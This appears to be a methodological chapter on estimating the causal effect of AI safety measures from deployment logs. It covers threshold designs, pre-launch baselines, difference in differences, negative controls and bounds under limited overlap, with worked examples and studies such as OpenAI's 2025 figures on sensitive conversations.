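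For a complicated rule, the analyst can estimate p by simulation. After putting the inputs on a common scale, the analyst draws many random points from a small ball around each case, runs the rule on them, and records the share it would treat. In the rule with two scores, suppose a conversation has a self-harm score of 0.79 and a low violence score. If the ball has a radius of 0.02, about 20% of the points in it reach the self-harm threshold, so the estimate of p is 0.20. The analyst keeps the cases with estimates strictly between 0 and 1 and compares those the rule would treat with those it wouldn't, adjusting for the estimate. If people don't always follow the rule, the analyst divides the difference in outcomes by the effect of the rule's decision on treatment, as in a fuzzy design.

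Narita and Yata applied this to US relief funding for hospitals during the Covid-19 pandemic. A simple regression implied that an extra $1 million allowed a hospital to take 5.58 more Covid patients. After adjusting for the approximate propensity score, they found no increase, and some estimates were negative. The simple regression's result apparently reflected differences between the hospitals that received more money and those that received less.

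The operator has to be able to run the old rule on new inputs. This is easy if the rule uses a few scores, but harder if it is a classifier that reads raw text, because a random point near a prompt's embedding may not correspond to any text a user could write. In that case it makes more sense to use the classifier's output scores as the inputs.

Users could still reword their prompts to get past one part of the boundary. *Manipulation Testing in Boundary Discontinuity Designs* (Bugni, Crippa and Restrepo, 2026) proposes a test that groups cases near the boundary by which part they are near. Without manipulation, each group should contain about as many treated cases as untreated ones. An excess of untreated cases in one group could show, for example, that users are evading the violence score, even if the total counts look balanced.

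### The traffic far above the threshold

The effect at a score of 0.80 is not enough to determine the effect across the 40,000 high-band conversations in the main example, where most of the harm occurs. The 4,000 closest to the threshold account for only about 24 of that band's 800 harms. An operator that applied the estimate of −0.40 points to the whole band would report that the measure prevented 160 harms. But the same effect at the threshold is compatible with different values of q, the band's harm rate without the measure. If q is 3%, the measure prevented 400 harms, and if q is 1.5%, it caused 200.

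Noise in the score does not solve this problem, because with the standard deviation of 0.02 used above, a conversation with an underlying score of 0.90 would fall below the threshold only about one time in 3.5 million. In a test using children's exam scores, Eckles and colleagues could estimate effects away from the threshold, but the confidence intervals widened with distance from it.

A second threshold would let the operator estimate the effect at another score. The main example already has one at the start of the middle band, say at 0.50. Suppose harm follows 0.10% of conversations there without the measure and 0.06% with it. The measure would then cut harm by 40% at both edges of the band, although by very different amounts in percentage points. This would help show how the effect changes with risk, but neither estimate would cover scores above the start of the high band. Harm is also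 so rare at 0.50 that the operator would need a very large log to measure the effect there.

Raising the threshold, say from 0.80 to 0.90 with the same classifier, would help more. Conversations that score between those values would then go untreated, so the operator could compare them with treated ones from before the change, provided that nothing else about the traffic changed. The change would also create a new discontinuity at 0.90. If 15,000 of the high-band conversations score between 0.80 and 0.90 and account for 200 of the 800 harms, the operator would learn how well the measure worked for them. The other 25,000, with 600 harms, would still have no untreated counterparts, so any estimate for them would depend on extrapolation.

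## Using logs from before the launch

Logs from before the launch contain untreated conversations at every level of risk, including scores far above the threshold, where the current log has none. They are the best evidence an operator already has about q, the harm rate the high band would have now without the measure, but they record the rate from an earlier period.

### From old harms to an expected count

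The operator starts by fitting a prognostic model, m̂, to the old logs. Those logs cover the high band, so the model doesn't have to extrapolate to it. The operator then uses the model to score each treated conversation in the current log, adds up the scores to get an expected number of harms, and subtracts the number that occurred:

harms prevented ≈ Σ m̂(Xᵢ) − Σ Yᵢ, summed over the treated conversations

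If the operator has retrained its risk classifier since the launch, a score of 0.90 may mean something different in the old logs, so the operator has to run one version over the conversations from both periods. It also has to use one version of the labeller that decides whether harm followed. An operator that kept the old scores but deleted the text can't rescore or relabel the old conversations.

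In the main example, suppose 5% of high-band conversations led to harm before the launch. At that rate, the 40,000 high-band conversations in the current log would have led to 2,000 harms instead of 800. The measure therefore prevented 1,200 harms there and, with the 60 of 150 from the middle band, 1,260 of 2,150 in all, or 59%. The table shows how this changes if the high band's true rate is no longer 5%:

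| High-band rate without the measure | Harms expected in treated traffic | Harms prevented | Share prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 2,550 | 1,660 | 65% |
| 5% | 2,150 | 1,260 | 59% |
| 4% | 1,750 | 860 | 49% |
| 1.85% | 890 | 0 | 0% |

Random variation matters much less than a change in the true harm rate. If the old log also had 40,000 high-band conversations, chance would typically move the expected count by no more than about 85 harms either way, while a change of one percentage point in the true rate would move it by 400.

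### What has to stay the same

The method replaces overlap between treated and untreated traffic with an assumption about time. For every kind of conversation x that now receives the measure:

E[Y(0) | X=x, treated now] = E[Y | X=x, before the launch]

The method assumes that harm given the covariates has not changed. It also needs overlap across time, meaning that every kind of conversation that is now treated must appear in the old logs. For example, if the product has supported a language only since the launch, the old logs have no conversations in that language to use.

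The assumption often fails because operators replace the underlying AI model. If a new model handles distress better, harm falls with or without the safety measure, but the comparison attributes the whole fall to the measure. The old logs also reflect the safeguards in force at the time, so the estimate is of the effect of adding the new measure to those safeguards.

New users cause a problem only if they differ from earlier users in ways the covariates don't capture. Suppose a quarter of the old high-band conversations came from new accounts, with a harm rate of 8%, and the rest came from older accounts, with a rate of 4%, for an average of 5%. If half now come from new accounts, the expected rate is 6%. A model that includes account age will predict this, but an operator that never recorded account age will still expect 5%, which is 400 harms too few in 40,000 conversations.

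News events can change how dangerous a conversation is even when its covariates stay the same, for example if coverage of a suicide leads vulnerable people to imitate it. A change in the definition of harm can reduce recorded harm without reducing actual harm. Determined users may also learn which words trigger the measure and avoid them. Their conversations then move into lower bands, and those left in the high band are less dangerous than the ones there before the launch.

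Operators may add a measure after an unusually bad month, when harm would probably have fallen anyway. Comparing later logs with that month's can then overstate the measure's effect. Using logs from a longer period before the launch reduces this error but includes older traffic, which may be less relevant.

The prognostic model also goes out of date. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* points out that every prediction model has an expiry date, usually unstated, and that acting on a model's predictions can make them inaccurate. An operator can't simply retrain the model on recent logs, because recent high-band conversations all received the measure.

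### Precedents from newly marketed drugs

Drug researchers face a similar shortage of comparisons when a medicine first goes on sale. Few patients have taken it, and doctors are still changing their minds about who should take it. One remedy is to fit a disease risk score to patients who took an older drug before the new one existed.

Kumamaru, Schneeweiss and colleagues (2016), in *Dimension reduction and shrinkage methods for high dimensional disease risk scores*, did this for major bleeding in patients taking warfarin or the newer dabigatran. They fitted their models to 10,014 people who started warfarin before dabigatran reached the US market, then scored 5,360 people who started warfarin and 3,874 who started dabigatran after the launch. From 1,500 common codes for diagnoses, procedures and drugs, they selected the 500 that best predicted bleeding.

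The historical group had only 254 bleeds, too few for a model with 500 codes. That model scored 0.86 on the patients used to fit it but 0.54 on later warfarin patients, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Condensing the codes into ten summary variables raised the later score to 0.66. The main example's old log would support a more detailed model because it has about 2,000 harms in the high band alone.

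Adjusting for the historical scores removed only part of the bias. Without adjustment, the odds of bleeding on dabigatran were 0.52 times those on warfarin. The best adjustment raised this ratio to 0.64, less than a third of the way to the 0.93 found in a randomised trial. In a second comparison, between two types of painkiller, the best adjustment lowered the ratio from 1.09 to 0.93, while trials suggested 0.50 to 0.64. Patients in the trials differed from those in the records, so the results could have differed somewhat even without bias.

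Bohn, Schneeweiss and colleagues (2019), in *Controlling Confounding in a Study of Oral Anticoagulants*, show how quickly a baseline can move. Their historical warfarin patients had 61 major bleeds per 1,000 person-years, but those who started warfarin after dabigatran arrived had 78. Dabigatran patients had 48, which is 21% below the old warfarin rate and 38% below the current one. (Adjusting for propensity scores reduced the second figure to 17%.)

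The later warfarin patients were older, and more of them had kidney problems. A risk score can account for such changes if it includes those factors, but the historical scores overestimated risk in the later period, especially for the 20% of patients with the highest scores. An operator whose model made the same error would expect too many harms in the high band and credit the measure with preventing harms that would not have happened anyway.

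Both drug studies compared dabigatran patients with warfarin patients from the same period and used the old score only to group similar people, so errors common to both groups largely cancelled. The operator has no comparison group from the same period in the high band, so any error in its expected count directly causes an error in the estimate.

### Rehearsing on periods without a launch

An operator can measure past drift by running the whole analysis on two periods before the launch. For example, it could fit the model to logs from one spring and predict the harms of the next, as if a measure had started in between. Since none did, any harms it appears to have prevented are errors. The gap between the two periods should be as long as the one in the real analysis, since a model that predicts well a month ahead may not do so a year ahead.

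Suppose the operator does several rehearsals, and the actual high-band rate is always within 0.5 percentage points of the predicted one. If the operator allows for twice that much drift since the launch, the rate without the measure could be between 4% and 6%, and the measure could have prevented between 860 and 1,660 harms. *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) attributes a similar rule to Rambachan and Roth, who limit the drift after a launch to a chosen multiple of the largest drift before it. The operator has to use judgement to choose the multiple, but readers can see it and substitute their own.

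The operator can also calculate the largest change over time that would still let it conclude that the measure works, as *Difference-in-Discontinuities* (2024) suggests. In the main example, the high band's rate could have fallen by up to 3.15 points for other reasons before the measure's overall benefit disappeared. That is more than six times the largest error in the rehearsals.

Rehearsals can't detect a change that coincided with the launch. If the operator released a new AI model on the same day as the measure, every rehearsal could succeed and the estimate would still combine the effects of both. If the measure was announced before the launch, users may also have changed their behaviour early, and that change could be mistaken for ordinary drift in the last rehearsal.

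### Difference in differences

Difference in differences estimates the drift that took place over the launch itself, using traffic that did not receive the measure. In the main example, the untreated half of the middle band can serve this purpose. Suppose the middle band's harm rate was 0.625% before the launch, compared with 0.50% among its untreated conversations now. Then:

effect in the high band = (2.00% − 5.00%) − (0.50% − 0.625%) = −2.875 percentage points

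By this estimate, the measure prevented 1,150 harms in the high band, slightly fewer than the 1,200 from the simple before-and-after comparison. The estimate assumes parallel trends, which here means that without the measure, the high band's rate would have fallen by the same amount as the middle band's.

But the middle band's fall of 0.125 points was also a fall of 20%. If the high band's rate would have fallen by the same percentage without the measure, it would now be 4%, and the measure prevented only 800 harms there, 350 fewer than the calculation in points gives. With the low band as the comparison, the calculation in points would be almost useless, because harm follows only 0.01% of conversations in that band and so its rate can fall by at most 0.01 points.

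*What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) shows that trends that are parallel in the original units will generally not be parallel in logarithms, which measure proportional change. *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (2020) proves that trends are parallel on every scale only if the whole distribution of untreated outcomes, not just its average, changes in parallel. If the outcome is each band's weekly harm rate, two bands whose rates differ tenfold are unlikely to meet that condition. An operator should therefore report results on both scales unless it has a reason to prefer one.

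The correction also adds uncertainty. If the old middle band had 375 harms among 60,000 conversations, and the current untreated half has 150 harms, the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 34%. Under the percentage version of the correction, the measure would then have prevented roughly 520 to 1,130 harms in the high band. Users who retry after the measure turns them away can also distort the comparison traffic.

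Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, combined difference in differences with rehearsals. They compared monthly posts in several kinds of Reddit community with posts in 90 hobby communities, over the same six calendar months before and after ChatGPT's launch. In communities for casual questions, such as r/explainlikeimfive, posts fell by 18.3% relative to the hobby communities (p = 0.002). On its own, this drop would suggest that people had started asking ChatGPT instead.

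They then repeated the analysis at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed. The casual-question communities showed a relative fall at every one of them, averaging about 18%, so the apparent effect was a continuation of an old decline. For 26 communities that give practical advice, the rehearsals averaged close to zero. The estimate at the real launch was a 5.1% rise, with an interval that ruled out any fall of more than 3.4%. The same method was thus trustworthy for one group of communities and badly misleading for another, and only the rehearsals distinguished the two. (The 66 results overlap in time, so their spread is not a valid margin of error.)

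### Outcomes the measure cannot affect

An operator can also look for changes that the measure could not have caused. A helpline banner, for example, can't affect what users wrote before it appeared. Suppose the operator counts how many users' first flagged conversations mention a recent self-harm injury before the banner. Based on the old logs, it expects 500, but it finds 400. People in the high band now seem to be at lower risk than before, or at least less willing to mention an injury. If harm without the measure fell by the same 20%, q is 4% and the measure prevented 860 harms instead of 1,260.

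Medical researchers call such outcomes negative controls. *Bias, Precision and Timeliness of Historical (Background) Rate Comparison Methods* (Li, Lai and colleagues, 2021) tests a standard method of monitoring vaccine safety on 93 negative controls, all health problems that the vaccines could not plausibly cause. The method compares the rate of a health problem after vaccination with its rate in the general population a year earlier. Without adjustment, it raised false alarms for 30% to 100% of the negative controls, depending on the vaccine and the database. After adjustment for age and sex, 12 of 13 analyses still raised false alarms for at least 40% of them.

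Some of these errors probably arose because vaccinated people differ from the general population. An operator avoids part of that problem by comparing conversations that have the same risk scores. Still, the study shows that a narrow margin of error doesn't make an estimate accurate when the baseline is wrong. Li and colleagues corrected the false alarm rate by measuring the typical error on the negative controls and allowing for it in every other estimate, but the method then missed more of the real effects they had added to the data. The correction also requires many negative controls, and an operator may struggle to think of more than a few.

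*Vaccine Safety Surveillance Using Routinely Collected Healthcare Data* likewise found that historical comparisons tended to exaggerate risk, while designs that compare each person with themselves at another time seemed less biased. Operators who can follow users over time can also compare each user with themselves, but this comparison is less reliable when the user's behaviour triggers the measure.

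### Why users improve after a moderator steps in

Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues (2019) studied this weakness in *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy*, using ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. They asked whether removing a rule-breaking comment improved its author's later behaviour.

The study first used an interrupted time series, which fits one trend before an event and another after it, then looks for a jump or a change of slope. For each of 2,752 removed comments, it compared the commenter's ten comments before the removed one with their ten after the removal. Afterwards, commenters broke fewer rules, swore less, changed more people's minds and commented more often.

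But the event in this analysis included both the user's offending comment and a moderator's removal of it. Rule-breaking had been rising until then, so users may have posted the comment when they were angriest and then calmed down on their own. An AI operator would see the same pattern if a measure triggered at the worst moment of a user's crisis.

To separate the two parts, the researchers used delays in moderation. About 40% of removals took more than two hours, and some users kept commenting in the meantime. For these users, the researchers compared the last comment made between the offending comment and its removal with the first one made after the removal. To account for the passage of time, they matched each user with another whose offending comment stayed up slightly longer. If a moderator removed one user's comment after two hours and the other's after two and a half, the second user's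 behaviour just before and after the two-hour mark showed how behaviour would change with time alone.

This left 775 matched pairs for comments in other threads and 1,139 for comments in the same thread. Removal reduced rule-breaking in both settings, but the researchers found no convincing evidence that it caused any of the other improvements. In the same thread, for example, users wrote longer comments after a removal, but so did the matched users whose comments were still up.

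The design assumes that the length of the delay is unrelated to how users behave, an assumption that would fail if moderators dealt with the worst offenders first. It also covers only one comment before the removal and one after, and only users who stayed active under the same account. Users left the forum at somewhat higher rates after a removal, and the study can't show whether those who left would have improved.

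An AI operator could use this approach where human reviewers take hours or days to restrict an account. It wouldn't work for a banner or block that takes effect immediately, because there is no delay to study.

The date a study starts following people can create a similar illusion. Users joined the Nextdoor trials on a day when they visited the site, so activity spiked that day in both groups. Grüning and Katsaros could separate the spike from the effect of hiding posts because they had a control group. If they had only compared the treated users before and after, they could have mistaken the return to normal activity for an effect of hiding posts.

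### OpenAI's October 2025 figures

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the best-known before-and-after figures for an AI safety update. On 3 October 2025, the company updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. It estimated that responses falling short of its guidelines were 65% to 80% less common than with the version of GPT-5 released on 15 August. The table gives the results by topic. The clinicians compared the new model with the older GPT-4o, while the automated tests used the August version as the baseline.

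| Topic | Fall in non-compliant responses in use | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Fall in undesired responses, rated by clinicians | Automated test, August to October |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 0.07% | 0.01% | 39% (677 responses) | 27% to 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 0.15% | 0.05% | 52% (630 responses) | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | about 80% | 0.15% | 0.03% | 42% (507 responses) | 50% to 97% |

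OpenAI estimated the shares of users and messages that show possible signs of each problem. It cautioned that such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can greatly change the results, and that later figures may not be comparable with these. Clinicians agreed on whether a response was desirable in 71% to 77% of cases. Two people who each labeled half the responses desirable at random would agree 50% of the time.

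OpenAI did not publish the rates of non-compliant responses behind the percentages, the dates of the periods it compared, the number of real conversations it sampled or any margins of error. It also did not describe a comparison group or say whether it adjusted for changes in who was using ChatGPT and what they asked. For self-harm, it attributed the fall to "additional safeguards and the improved model" together. Around the same time, it had also expanded access to crisis hotlines and begun sending some sensitive conversations to safer models.

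Without those details, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the fall the model update caused. If non-compliant responses would have become 20% less common anyway, the update reduced the remainder by 56%, not 65%. Drift alone seems unlikely to explain such large falls within a few months, and the clinicians' ratings also suggest an improvement. The figures are therefore reasonable evidence that the responses improved, but weak evidence of how much.

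The automated tests add less evidence than their large gains suggest. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built them around cases where its existing models did not yet give ideal responses. OpenAI created the tests for mental health and emotional reliance after the August model's launch, then ran them on that model. A model scores low by design on a test built from its own failures, and a different model would probably score higher even if it were no safer overall.

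Even when a measure launches for everyone at once, evaluators can publish how they estimated its effect. In May 2025, the Chinese social network Weibo began paying users for approved notes that correct misleading posts. *When Platforms Pay Users to Correct Misinformation* (Lin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used data from the 90 days before the launch to forecast nine daily measures for the 90 days after it, and also tested the method on placebo dates. The numbers of contributors and notes rose well above the forecast, the quality of the notes matched it, and likes, comments and reposts per note fell below it. The study had no control group, so another change at Weibo in the same week could have affected the results, but readers can see what was compared and judge that risk. OpenAI has since described its method more explicitly for a different kind of test. For GPT-5.5, it took recent conversations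 with an earlier model and had GPT-5.5 generate a new final reply, so changes in prompts over time don't affect the comparison.

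## Bounds and extrapolation for traffic with no counterpart

An operator that has no logs from before the launch, or doesn't trust the ones it has, can still work out which effects are consistent with its current log. When data and assumptions narrow an effect only to a range, statisticians call the effect partially identified and the ends of the range its bounds. The width of the range depends on what the operator is willing to assume about q, the high band's harm rate without the measure.

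### Worst-case bounds

Charles Manski and James Robins independently derived the simplest bounds around 1990. They assumed neither overlap nor the absence of hidden confounding, only that the outcome has known limits. Each average splits into a part the log contains and a part it doesn't:

E[Y(1)] = P(A=1) × E[Y | A=1] + P(A=0) × E[Y(1) | A=0]

E[Y(0)] = P(A=0) × E[Y | A=0] + P(A=1) × E[Y(0) | A=1]

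The log gives every factor except the last in each line. That factor is a harm rate, so it must be between 0 and 1. In the main example, this puts the harm rate over all traffic between 0.089% and 93.089% with the measure and between 0.024% and 7.024% without it. The average effect, which is the first rate minus the second, is therefore between −6.9 and +93.1 percentage points.

That range is 100 percentage points wide for any log, because the treated and untreated shares add up to one. It also always includes zero, since each conversation might have ended the same way with or without the measure.

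### Bounding only the traffic without comparisons

Susmann and colleagues narrow the range by assuming no hidden confounding, which lets them use comparisons wherever the log has them. They choose a threshold c between 0 and ½ and use the worst case for a missing outcome only where the propensity score e is within c of 0 or 1. For the harm rate without the measure, the split is now:

E[Y(0)] = E[ μ₀(X) × 1{e < 1 − c} ] + P(e ≥ 1 − c) × E[Y(0) | e ≥ 1 − c]

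As before, μ₀(X) is the harm rate without the measure, while 1{…} equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The first term is identified. The last factor could be anything from 0 to 1. Treating E[Y(1)] the same way and subtracting gives:

ψ − P(e ≥ 1 − c) ≤ average effect ≤ ψ + P(e ≤ c)

where ψ = E[ μ₁(X) × 1{e > c} ] − E[ μ₀(X) × 1{e < 1 − c} ]

In the main example, ψ is 0.098% − 0.039% = +0.059 points. It compares harm with the measure in the upper two bands to harm without it in the lower two, so it is not the effect on any group of conversations. The high band is 4% of traffic and the low band is 90%, so the average effect lies between −3.9 and +90.1 points. This range is 94 points wide, only 6 points narrower than the worst-case bounds, because the middle band's comparison covers only 6% of the traffic.

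The effect on the treated has a smaller gap, because only the high band lacks comparisons. Setting q to 1 and 0 in the earlier formula, (740 − 40,000q)/70,000, gives a range from −56.1 to +1.1 points. The measure may have prevented 39,260 harms or caused 740, so the log doesn't show whether it reduced or increased harm.

The upper end is much closer to zero because the measure can't have caused more harms in the high band than the 800 that occurred there. If fewer than 60 had occurred, the middle band's benefit would have outweighed them and the operator would know that the measure helped.

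It is harder to show that the average effect differs from zero, because its bounds exclude zero only if ψ is below −P(e ≤ c) or above P(e ≥ 1 − c). Suppose a measure cuts harm from 0.50% to 0.30% wherever the log has comparisons. The bounds can then show a benefit only if the operator leaves less than about 0.2% of traffic permanently untreated. That is 2,000 conversations in a million, whereas the operator in the main example leaves 900,000 untreated. When harm is rare, such bounds are informative about the average effect only if the share of traffic without comparisons is smaller than the effect.

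### Where these bounds are informative

The bounds do much better when effects are large and few cases lack comparisons. Susmann and colleagues simulated a treatment that raised the chance of an outcome by 22.7 percentage points. About 5% of people were almost certain to receive the treatment and another 5% almost certain not to. The table compares the bounds, including their margin of error, with the 95% interval of a doubly robust estimate. The second pair of rows covers only datasets with at least one weight above 100.

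| Datasets | People | Average width, bounds | Average width, doubly robust | Effect detected, bounds | Effect detected, doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 34% | 51% |
| All | 1,000 | 0.21 | 0.90 | 100% | 57% |
| With an extreme weight | 100 | 0.46 | 1.90 | 49% | 3% |
| With an extreme weight | 1,000 | 0.20 | 1.35 | 100% | 31% |

The doubly robust interval gets wider on average as the sample grows, because a larger sample is more likely to include someone with an extreme weight. Extreme weights affect the median width less. Among all datasets of 1,000 people, the median width was 0.19, slightly narrower than the 0.21 for the bounds.

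A small threshold c leaves extreme weights in the identified part, while a large one puts more people in the worst-case part. Susmann and colleagues try many thresholds and keep the tightest limits, after widening every interval to account for the search. In their experience, this raises the multiplier on the standard error from the usual 1.96 to about 2.1.

They also analysed 5,735 patients in the right heart catheterisation data. The bounds implied that the procedure lowered 30-day survival by between 3 and 10 percentage points, while the doubly robust interval ran from −100 to +100. The bounds were narrow because very few patients had extreme propensity scores. However, the doubly robust interval was an unusually weak benchmark. *Estimating the average treatment effect under limited overlap via Polynomial Approximation* (Orihara, Komukai and Li, 2026) adjusted for 48 covariates in the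 same data instead of 72, and ordinary weighting then gave an increase in deaths of 5.3 points, with an interval from 2.4 to 8.3.

In three of six datasets, the doubly robust interval covered every possible value, while the bounds were 2 to 8 points wide. The bounds did worst in a dataset where only 7% of cases were treated, the same share as in the main example. There, the bounds were 74 points wide and the doubly robust interval was 64 points wide.

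The ranking can reverse when harms are rare. In the version of the example where time-outs leave 40 high-band conversations untreated, the ordinary 95% interval for the average effect over the top two bands is about 4 points wide. Using the worst case for the high band would make the range 40 points wide, because that band holds 40% of the two bands' traffic. The ordinary interval is unreliable with so few harms, but even 40 outcomes are better evidence about q than knowing only that it lies between 0 and 1.

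### What each added assumption buys

An operator can usually defend a narrower range for q than 0 to 100%. Susmann and colleagues therefore replace the worst case with limits the analyst chooses. The table shows the number of harms prevented in the treated traffic under several assumptions. A negative number means the measure caused harms.

| Assumption about the high band | Range for q | Harms prevented | Effect on the treated (points) |
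|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% to 100% | −740 to 39,260 | −56.1 to +1.1 |
| Untreated harm does not fall as the risk score rises | 1% to 100% | −340 to 39,260 | −56.1 to +0.5 |
| The measure never raises harm | 2% to 100% | 60 to 39,260 | −56.1 to −0.1 |
| Untreated harm is at most 10% | 0% to 10% | −740 to 3,260 | −4.7 to +1.1 |
| The measure never raises harm, and untreated harm is at most 10% | 2% to 10% | 60 to 3,260 | −4.7 to −0.1 |

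The second row uses the example's earlier assumption that, without the measure, the harm rate at the threshold score of 0.80 is 1.00%. If the classifier ranks conversations well, the average rate above the threshold should be at least as high. This assumption is fairly mild, but it rules out few possibilities.

Assuming that the measure never raises harm settles the sign of its effect, which is much of what the operator wanted to learn. The assumption would be reasonable for a discreet helpline banner, but less so for a measure that interrupts someone in a crisis. It provides no evidence that the measure helps in the high band, where the lowest possible benefit is still zero. The 60 harms all come from the middle band, and allowing for chance would lower that figure to about 30.

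The 10% cap lowers the upper end the most. An operator could take such a cap from earlier logs, with a margin for drift. If the operator makes both assumptions for all traffic, the average effect lies between −0.34 and −0.01 points, compared with an original range 94 points wide. Most of that improvement comes from the low band, where 90 harms occurred without the measure. If the measure never raises harm, at most 90 would occur there with it.

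An operator that only needs the sign can concentrate on showing that q is above the break-even rate of 1.85%.

### Limiting how quickly harm can change

A cap on q ignores what the log shows about similar conversations. Among conversations that score 0.79, the untreated harm rate is close to 1%, and a jump to 50% at 0.81 would be hard to believe. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2024), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, turn this intuition into bounds. Their subject is estimating how one decision rule would perform from data that another rule generated. They assume that the average outcome m is Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most L for each unit of distance between two cases:

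|m(x) − m(x′)| ≤ L × distance(x, x′)

For a conversation x without comparisons, each comparable conversation x′ sets a floor of m(x′) − L × distance and a ceiling of m(x′) + L × distance. The bounds for x are the highest floor and the lowest ceiling. Khan and colleagues prove that two conversations that both lack comparisons never tighten each other's bounds. The distance from a comparable conversation to x through a third conversation is at least as long as the direct distance, so a limit calculated through the third is no tighter. This gives a formula that a computer can evaluate quickly even for fairly large datasets.

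In the main example, suppose the high band's average score is 0.90, which is 0.10 above the threshold. If untreated harm doesn't fall as the score rises, q is at least 1%, and L sets its upper limit:

| Largest rise in untreated harm per 0.1 of score | Highest possible q | Result for the treated traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 points | 1.3% | Caused 220 to 340 harms |
| 1 point | 2.0% | Between 340 caused and 60 prevented |
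| 2 points | 3.0% | Between 340 caused and 460 prevented |
| 5 points | 6.0% | Between 340 caused and 1,660 prevented |

With the smallest L, the operator would conclude that the measure does more harm than good, but with any L above 0.85 points, it couldn't tell whether the measure does more harm or more good.

Khan and colleagues tested how the bounds depend on L, using a standard dataset of 1,299 yeast samples in four classes. A decision rule guessed each sample's class, and the outcome was 1 if the guess was right. The rule that generated the data never made a guess that the rule under evaluation had less than a 5% chance of making. With L = 1, the bounds contained the true success rate in 41% of runs with 1,000 cases, but in none with 3,000 or more. In the larger samples, the fitted model was steeper than L allowed, so no valid bounds existed. With L = 2, the bounds held up at larger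 sample sizes than with L = 1, but failed in about nine out of ten runs with 10,000 cases.

With L = 5, the bounds contained the true rate in 98% of runs at that size. But the covariates ranged from 0 to 1, and L = 5 allows the expected outcome to change from 0 to 1 when one covariate changes by 0.2. The expected outcome for one case therefore doesn't limit the expected outcome for another case further away than that.

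The second test used 16,628 visits to Yahoo's front page from a single hour in 2009, when Yahoo chose the featured article at random. Khan and colleagues discarded visits to imitate a rule that showed only promising articles to users who seemed unlikely to click. They then estimated the click rate under looser rules, for which 4% to 17% of visits had no comparison. An outcome model alone overestimated the click rate. With L = 1, the bounds were 74% to 92% narrower than the worst-case bounds, and with larger values of L they consistently overlapped the interval from the full random data. A deployment log has no such random data for the high band, so its operator can't run the same check.

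Khan and colleagues provide no margin of error for their bounds. *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (Koo, Stuart and colleagues, 2026) provides one for treatments that come in varying amounts. The paper studies pesticide exposure and high blood pressure among women in California's Salinas Valley. Exposures to most pesticide classes rose and fell together, so the data held few examples of one changing without the others. An analysis that assumed overlap and one that used bounds reached different conclusions about whether a change in exposure with few examples in the data affects the risk. An operator that always strengthens several safety measures together would have the same trouble separating their effects.

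### Where the smoothness limit comes from

The data can show that L is too small, but not that it is large enough. Khan and colleagues suggest using the steepest slope of the fitted model where comparisons exist as the minimum. Harm may change faster elsewhere, and they consider choosing a value above the minimum a subjective judgement about the problem. The minimum also depends on the model. Decision trees predict in steps, so they can make L look very large.

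Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, avoid choosing L by assuming that slopes outside the data are no more extreme than slopes inside it. Suppose untreated harm in the main example rises in a straight line from 0.10% at a score of 0.50 to 1.00% at 0.80. The steepest and shallowest slopes are then both 0.3 points per 0.1 of score. The two bounds meet at q = 1.3%, and the operator would report with no apparent uncertainty that the measure caused 220 harms. If q is really 3%, the measure prevented 460. (A version of the assumption that limits how sharply the curve bends would give the same answer, since a straight line has no bend.)

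Ma, Huang and Namkoong (2025), in *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap*, raise L until the conclusion fails, then ask whether that value is plausible given the slopes where overlap exists. They criticise Khan and colleagues for relying on an accurate fitted model, which small samples may not provide. Their own method uses ordinary inference where there is overlap and, elsewhere, a worst-case interval that allows for sampling error. It assumes normally distributed noise, which is a poor fit for rare yes-or-no harms.

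In the example, this approach would start from the conclusion that the measure raised harm. That conclusion holds until L reaches 0.85 points. An analyst might call it robust because 0.85 is nearly three times the slope in the middle band, but logged harm with the measure rises faster than that, from 0.60% at the threshold to an average of 2.00% across the high band, or 1.4 points for a 0.1 increase in average score. If untreated harm can rise equally fast, q could be as high as 2.4%, and the measure could have prevented 220 harms. The treated outcomes don't determine L for untreated traffic, but they are a good reason not to take L from the middle band.

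### Extrapolating to a single number

An outcome model that predicts harm in the high band makes a stronger assumption of the same kind as smoothness, because it uses a single curve instead of allowing every curve up to a certain steepness. A straight line through the two untreated rates at 0.50 and 0.80 gives q = 1.3%, so the measure would have caused 220 harms. A logistic curve through the same two points gives about 2.1% at the band's average score. Because this curve bends upwards, the band's average rate would be at least that high, and the measure would have prevented at least 110 harms.

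The extrapolated rate depends on the scale of the covariate as well as the shape of the curve. The earlier logistic curve, which used band numbers instead of scores, predicted about 20%, and the untreated data give no reason to prefer either scale.

Orihara and colleagues move the extrapolation elsewhere. They give each kind of conversation an importance of:

g = { e(1 − e) }^β

Setting β to 1 gives the overlap-weighted effect, and setting it to 0 gives the average effect. The method estimates the effect at 50 values of β between a chosen minimum and 0.99, where extreme scores affect the estimates less, then fits a polynomial to those estimates and extrapolates to β = 0. A lower minimum shortens the extrapolation but includes noisier estimates.

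The method is valid if a polynomial of the chosen degree describes the path closely enough that the leftover error is small compared with sampling error. Orihara and colleagues acknowledge that this condition doesn't hold exactly in general, and they recommend trying other degrees and starting points. They also offer a doubly robust version, but it doesn't protect against a polynomial of the wrong shape.

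In simulations with limited overlap, 2,000 people and a true effect of 0.75, they compared these methods:

| Method | Bias | Typical error | Intervals containing the true effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weighting | 0.19 | 0.81 | 65% |
| Overlap weights | 0.37 | 0.38 | 11% |
| Polynomial, degree chosen by the method | 0.09 | 0.44 | 92% |
| Polynomial, degree 4 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 69% |
| Doubly robust | 0.01 | 0.30 | 88% |
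| Doubly robust with polynomial, degree chosen by the method | 0.02 | 0.24 | 91% |

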